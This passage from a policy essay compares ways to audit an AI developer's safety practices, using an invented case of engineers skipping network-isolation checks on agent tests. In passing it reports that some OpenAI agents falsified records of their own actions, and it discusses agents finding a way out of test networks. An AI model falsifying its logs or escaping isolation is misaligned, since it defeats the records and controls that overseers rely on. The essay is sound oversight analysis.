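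Gaps in the logs cause false flags. If logging fails for 20 of the 1,000 tests, the script will wrongly flag about 19 that engineers checked properly, along with the 50 they didn't. The auditor could ignore tests without logs, but then anyone could hide a skipped check by removing its log. The agents being tested must also be unable to alter the log, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

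Someone also has to think of making the comparison. Business jets recorded skipped control tests for years before the industry searched the data for them. Even a complete log doesn't show why engineers skip the check, and the developer needs to know the reason to stop them.

### What 40 people know

Engineers who take the shortcut know why, and so do some of their colleagues. Suppose that 40 people know about it and that each has a 3% chance of reporting it during the year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

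1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%.

The chance of at least one report depends heavily on how safe people feel. It would be about 92% if a trusted confidential scheme raised each person's chance of reporting to 6%, and about 33% if a recent dismissal lowered each person's chance to 1%.

However, colleagues rarely decide independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group has come to see the shortcut as normal and nobody reports it. Otherwise, each person independently has a 6% chance of reporting it. The average is still 3% per person, but the chance of at least one report falls from 70% to about 46%, and adding more people who share the same view would hardly raise it.

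A report might explain that the check takes 20 minutes and that engineers skip it when a manager is waiting for results. The engineers who signed the false forms are best placed to report this, but a scheme copied from aviation would give them little protection, because an ASAP committee must exclude any report that appears to involve intentional falsification. A colleague who noticed the false forms would still be protected. The developer could offer a one-time amnesty for forms signed before a certain date. That would encourage engineers to disclose the habit without excusing anyone who continued it, though critics of immunity would still object.

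### Observers, evaluators and surprise visits

In an audit modelled on LOSA, a trained observer would sit with engineers during ordinary tests, record no names and promise that nobody would be punished. If she watched 20 tests and the engineers worked as usual, she would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one skipped check. If they skipped only 1% of checks while she watched, the chance would be 18%. A script would be much more effective at finding this shortcut.

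The observer may also notice problems that the script would pass. Suppose an engineer confirms that the network is isolated, then connects it to a company server to install software and forgets to disconnect it. The agent now has a possible way out, even though the form and the log agree and no rule mentions the server. An observer would see this happen and could ask about it. But observing 20 one-hour tests would take her more than two working weeks if each form took three or four hours to complete, as it does for LOSA observers. The engineers would also have to believe her promise of anonymity, which is harder if only a dozen people run the tests.

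An embedded evaluator could run the script, read the team's messages and talk to engineers, if her agreement with the company allowed all three. She might notice that one engineer signs 30 forms within a minute every Friday, ask him why, and check the next month whether anything had changed. No other single method provides both the records and the explanation. However, the developer has to give an outsider lasting access to its secrets and its employees' time, and she may gradually adopt the team's view of what is normal. If her agreement left out the company's own safety rules, as the four agreements at OpenAI do, she would have no reason to open the forms.

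If an inspector arrives unannounced in the morning and watches that day's tests, word will spread through the company's messaging system within minutes and engineers will probably make every check. She would do better to copy the logs for the previous day's tests, because it is too late for engineers to make any checks they skipped. About 33 tests start on a typical day, so she would have about an 82% chance of finding at least one skipped check. If she instead tried the connections of 33 running tests, her chance of finding one that was unchecked and open would be under 2%.

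Unannounced inspections are most useful when a company controls its own records and could alter them before a scheduled visit. If the logs were stored where the company could not change them, an inspector could request them on any date without needing surprise. Unannounced inspections would also disrupt work, and they require a legal right of entry that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act provides.

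### How AI development differs from aviation

NASA receives about 11,000 reports a month from crews of many airlines, so it can hide the source of a report. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and perhaps a dozen people at each know how a particular test network works. A report that describes the forgotten server could identify both the company and the team, even with every name removed.

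*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, suggests replacing free text with broad categories, each large enough to conceal any single report. Broader categories carry less detail, as the paper acknowledges, and that loss could be serious. The danger at Dulles in 1974 lay in how pilots understood the words "cleared for approach", and a report filed only under "navigation" would not have warned anyone. The paper also suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and courts. A few specialists could then read the full account while everyone else saw only the category.

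AI developers also change their procedures far more often than airlines do. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which describes an accelerated review that takes six to eight weeks. If the developer revises its isolation procedure every month, even that review will cover a version already replaced once or twice. Brundage and colleagues propose periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and using software to monitor continuously for changes in settings. The invented script fits this approach well because it can run after every test.

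Frequent revision of rules can also hide unsafe practice. When engineers keep skipping a check, their manager can change the rule to require it only once a week. The script then finds no violations, although the work is just as risky. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, which revised its paperwork to match its practice. To notice this, an auditor has to keep the old versions of the rule and ask what evidence justified each change.

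She also has no outside standard to judge the company by. The Gulfstream's manufacturer specified a control test before takeoff, so the NTSB could measure the crew against it. An AI developer usually writes its own rules, so an auditor can show that engineers broke a rule but not that the rule was strict enough. If auditors check each developer only against its own rules, a developer with fewer rules will have fewer violations. Some questions do have a right answer, such as whether a network is connected to the internet, and a second team could repeat the check, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

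Trade secrets make all of this harder. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, companies that fear exposing their intellectual property may report less. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where similar concerns contributed to the lack of verification. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. But auditors often need less access to sensitive material than companies fear. For example, an auditor can count skipped checks from firewall logs without learning anything about how the model works.

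An AI developer is in one respect much easier to oversee than an airline, because it already keeps records of test settings, code changes, staff messages and agents' actions. An airliner's recorders store flight data and the pilots' voices, but the voice recorder soon overwrites older audio, and neither recorder shows why pilots act as they do. But the developer's records also reveal a great deal about employees. If engineers believe that someone is reading their messages for admissions, they will probably discuss shortcuts in person, and the message logs will become less useful for finding the shortcuts an auditor is looking for.

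The largest difference may be who does the work. If the developer lets an AI agent set up its tests, confirm isolation and complete the forms, perhaps only two people would understand the process well enough to notice a problem. If each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report falls from 70% to about 6%. An observer could not sit beside a person doing the work and would have to read the agent's transcripts instead.

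The pattern of errors could change too. Fifty engineers drift at different speeds, but one update to an agent's instructions could make it skip the check in all 1,000 tests that night. Anyone who examined even one of those tests would easily find the problem. The developer could also program the system to block each test until the network passes the check, so that nobody can skip it. Gulfstream's interlock had a similar purpose, and the FAA approved it from drawings without testing whether it worked. Someone would still need to open a connection deliberately from time to time to see whether the system blocks the test.

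### Proposals for reporting and investigation

Proposals to share information about AI incidents came several years before the break-ins of 2026. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explained that developers hold back because the company that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment, while everyone benefits from the lesson. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that each company has even less reason to disclose if it doubts that its competitors will. It proposed anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party until governments could require reporting.

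Both proposals hide the company's identity, whereas NASA's scheme hides the identity of the person who reports. This matters in the invented case because the company can disclose the skipped checks only if its managers know about them, and the 40 people who know may not include any managers. A company's disclosure can also be incomplete, as Southwest's was in 2007.

By 2025 several writers were looking to aviation for a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited NASA's scheme as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that models can show unexpected abilities after release, so earlier tests will not anticipate every kind of incident. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found no dedicated, secure system for reporting such incidents. It said companies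 were unsure what liability they would incur by documenting an incident, and called for confidential channels that experts could use. It also recommended sending regulators regular summaries of trends, so that private analysis would lead to some public accountability.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposed in 2026 that the EU separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and create independent authorities to investigate them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the proposal and draws a broader lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators belong to separate institutions. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The American record supports keeping investigators separate from regulators. The NTSB named the FAA's failures as a contributing cause at Bedford and again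 after the door plug blew out, which an FAA investigator would have found harder to do.

European aviation law combines a duty to report with protection for the person who reports. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) leaves accident investigation to separate national authorities. *Beyond Predictable Paths* highlights the regulation's combination of mandatory and voluntary reports, removal of identifying details, and a *just culture*, which spares people punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. The engineer with the false form would not be protected here either.

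Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the company that provides a high-risk AI system must itself investigate serious incidents involving the system, according to the law firm Freshfields. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This preserves the evidence, but the company still decides what to ask about its own conduct.

Separating reports from liability could shield a company from the people it has harmed. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a strict version in aviation, where information collected in a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Supporters can reply that the protection only needs to cover the report, not the underlying facts. If an engineer reported the 50 tests to a confidential scheme, a court could still order the developer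 to produce the firewall logs. But a victim who never learned of the report might not know which logs to ask for.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, sets out a more forceful scheme, in which a government agency investigates. It works in three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a *national security case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this argument.
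2. The developer tells the agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and relevant documents. It can then require every relevant developer to improve its safety procedures.

The definition in the first phase covers events that have caused no harm. If the developer's case claims that it runs hacking tests only on verified, isolated networks, then 50 skipped checks weaken that claim and the developer must report them. They would almost certainly not count as critical safety incidents under California's definition. The third phase would also share the lesson with other companies. Nobody did this after an airline crew descended too early towards Dulles in October 1974.

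The scheme also has gaps. A developer could make vague claims in its case so that fewer events would contradict them, unless the agency insisted on precise ones. The 24-hour deadline, like those in existing laws, starts only on discovery, so the developer gains nothing by running the script. Most importantly, Ortega limits the scheme to models that the public can use, which would have excluded the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too.

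### Auditors and overseers inside the company

An *internal audit* function examines a company's controls on behalf of its board. Its head reports directly to the board, so the managers who run the tests cannot easily block an unwelcome finding. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage serious risks adequately, but lets them decide how.

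Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, the systems around it, and the company's decisions and lines of responsibility. They rate the last kind as the cheapest and least disruptive, and its findings as the slowest to go out of date. But it would miss the skipped checks, because the auditor would confirm that the developer has a rule, someone responsible for it and a form for every test. They cite Equifax as a warning. The American credit-reporting company had documented procedures for handling risks and incidents but left a known software flaw unrepaired, which intruders exploited in 2017. To find the 50 tests, an auditor would have to examine the systems and see whether the control worked.

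Who employs the auditors also matters. Staff auditors know the company and can see its confidential information, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent but learns less about how people work, and may sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. They suggest that the specialists could sometimes rely on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of the most sensitive evidence. In the invented case, that could fail completely, because if a specialist asked whether engineers check every network, a manager who had seen 1,000 signed forms would honestly say yes.

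Frequent audits also take time from people who do safety work, and can leave them too tired of auditors to cooperate properly. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest repeated audits mainly for the riskiest areas or after an incident, with automated checks in between. These recommendations are based on experience in other industries and the researchers' judgement, since no AI developer has published a comparison of the options.

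Models that a company uses only internally need separate attention, because many safety rules apply when it releases a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and concluded that the word "deploy" in most of them could be read to include internal use. They recommend that developers set written conditions for who may use such a model and for what. A dedicated team would supervise its use through technical monitoring and human review, under an oversight board. Before using the model internally, the company would also give selected government agencies information about its abilities, test results and safeguards.

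In the invented case, this team would naturally own the script, and the board could stop the tests until engineers resumed the checks. The team and the board would still both be part of the company. The government would receive documents written before the tests began, which could describe the isolation rule perfectly without showing that engineers would ignore it 50 times.

### Objections to borrowing from other industries

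Critics often reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and harder to detect, private companies play a larger part in developing it, and its future is less predictable. Experts also disagree more about how dangerous it is.

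Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, make ambitious policies easier to discuss, and show which nuclear policies would not work for AI, and why. But she accepts that copying a policy directly requires much closer similarity.

Many of the objections matter less for inspection than for arms control. A country may be able to hide an AI project from foreign inspectors, but a resident inspector would go to a company whose location is already known. The speed of change matters more, because an inspector at an AI developer might find that last year's knowledge of its tests no longer applied, whereas a nuclear inspector can spend years learning one plant. The NRC's experience therefore supports placing an inspector on site with a right to look around, but it does not support keeping them there for several years, as the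 NRC usually does, on the grounds that long familiarity is useful.

The aviation comparison also has limits. Ansari compares AI oversight with aviation safety reporting, the monitoring of bank transactions and the monitoring of medicines after approval, and finds that none fits completely. He considers aviation the most useful guide to reporting incidents, but thinks transaction monitoring better suits the huge number of small requests that AI models answer. The log comparison in the invented case also resembles transaction monitoring, in that software examines every event and people look at the few that seem wrong.

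### The methods side by side

The last column is based on what companies, evaluators and governments had made public, so it may omit some developers' internal arrangements.

| Method | Practice it could reveal | Access required | Likely failure | Anything like it at an AI developer in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of forms | Missing or late signatures | Forms and written rules | False signatures pass | Yes, outside reviews of companies' risk reports |
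| Comparison of forms with logs | Checks that someone signed for but nobody made | Forms, a list of all tests and complete network logs | Logs are missing or altered, or nobody thinks of the comparison | Partly: Anthropic searched test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, but no developer has published a routine comparison |
| Confidential reporting | Shortcuts and the reasons for them | Employees' trust and a body that can protect them | The habit seems normal, or the details identify the reporter | Partly: California requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but no equivalent of NASA's scheme is known |
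| Observation of normal work | Workarounds that no rule covers | A place beside engineers, or agents' full transcripts | People take more care, or agents do the work | None known |
| Embedded evaluator | Patterns across records, messages and conversations | Continuing access to systems and staff | The agreement is too narrow, or the evaluator adopts the company's outlook | Yes, METR at Anthropic, and four narrower assessments at OpenAI |
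| Unannounced visit | False or missing records, before anyone can correct them | A legal right to enter and copy records | Staff change their behaviour once the inspector arrives | None known |
| Internal audit | Controls that exist on paper but do not work | Broad internal access and a direct line to the board | Auditors examine responsibilities but not systems, or the board ignores them | Unclear: Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of company-wide assurance in 2025 |
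| Independent investigation | Causes of an incident, including habits that preceded it | Models, complete records and private interviews | It starts after the harm, or the company limits its scope | Partly: METR investigated OpenAI's incident by invitation and agreed to investigate Anthropic's |
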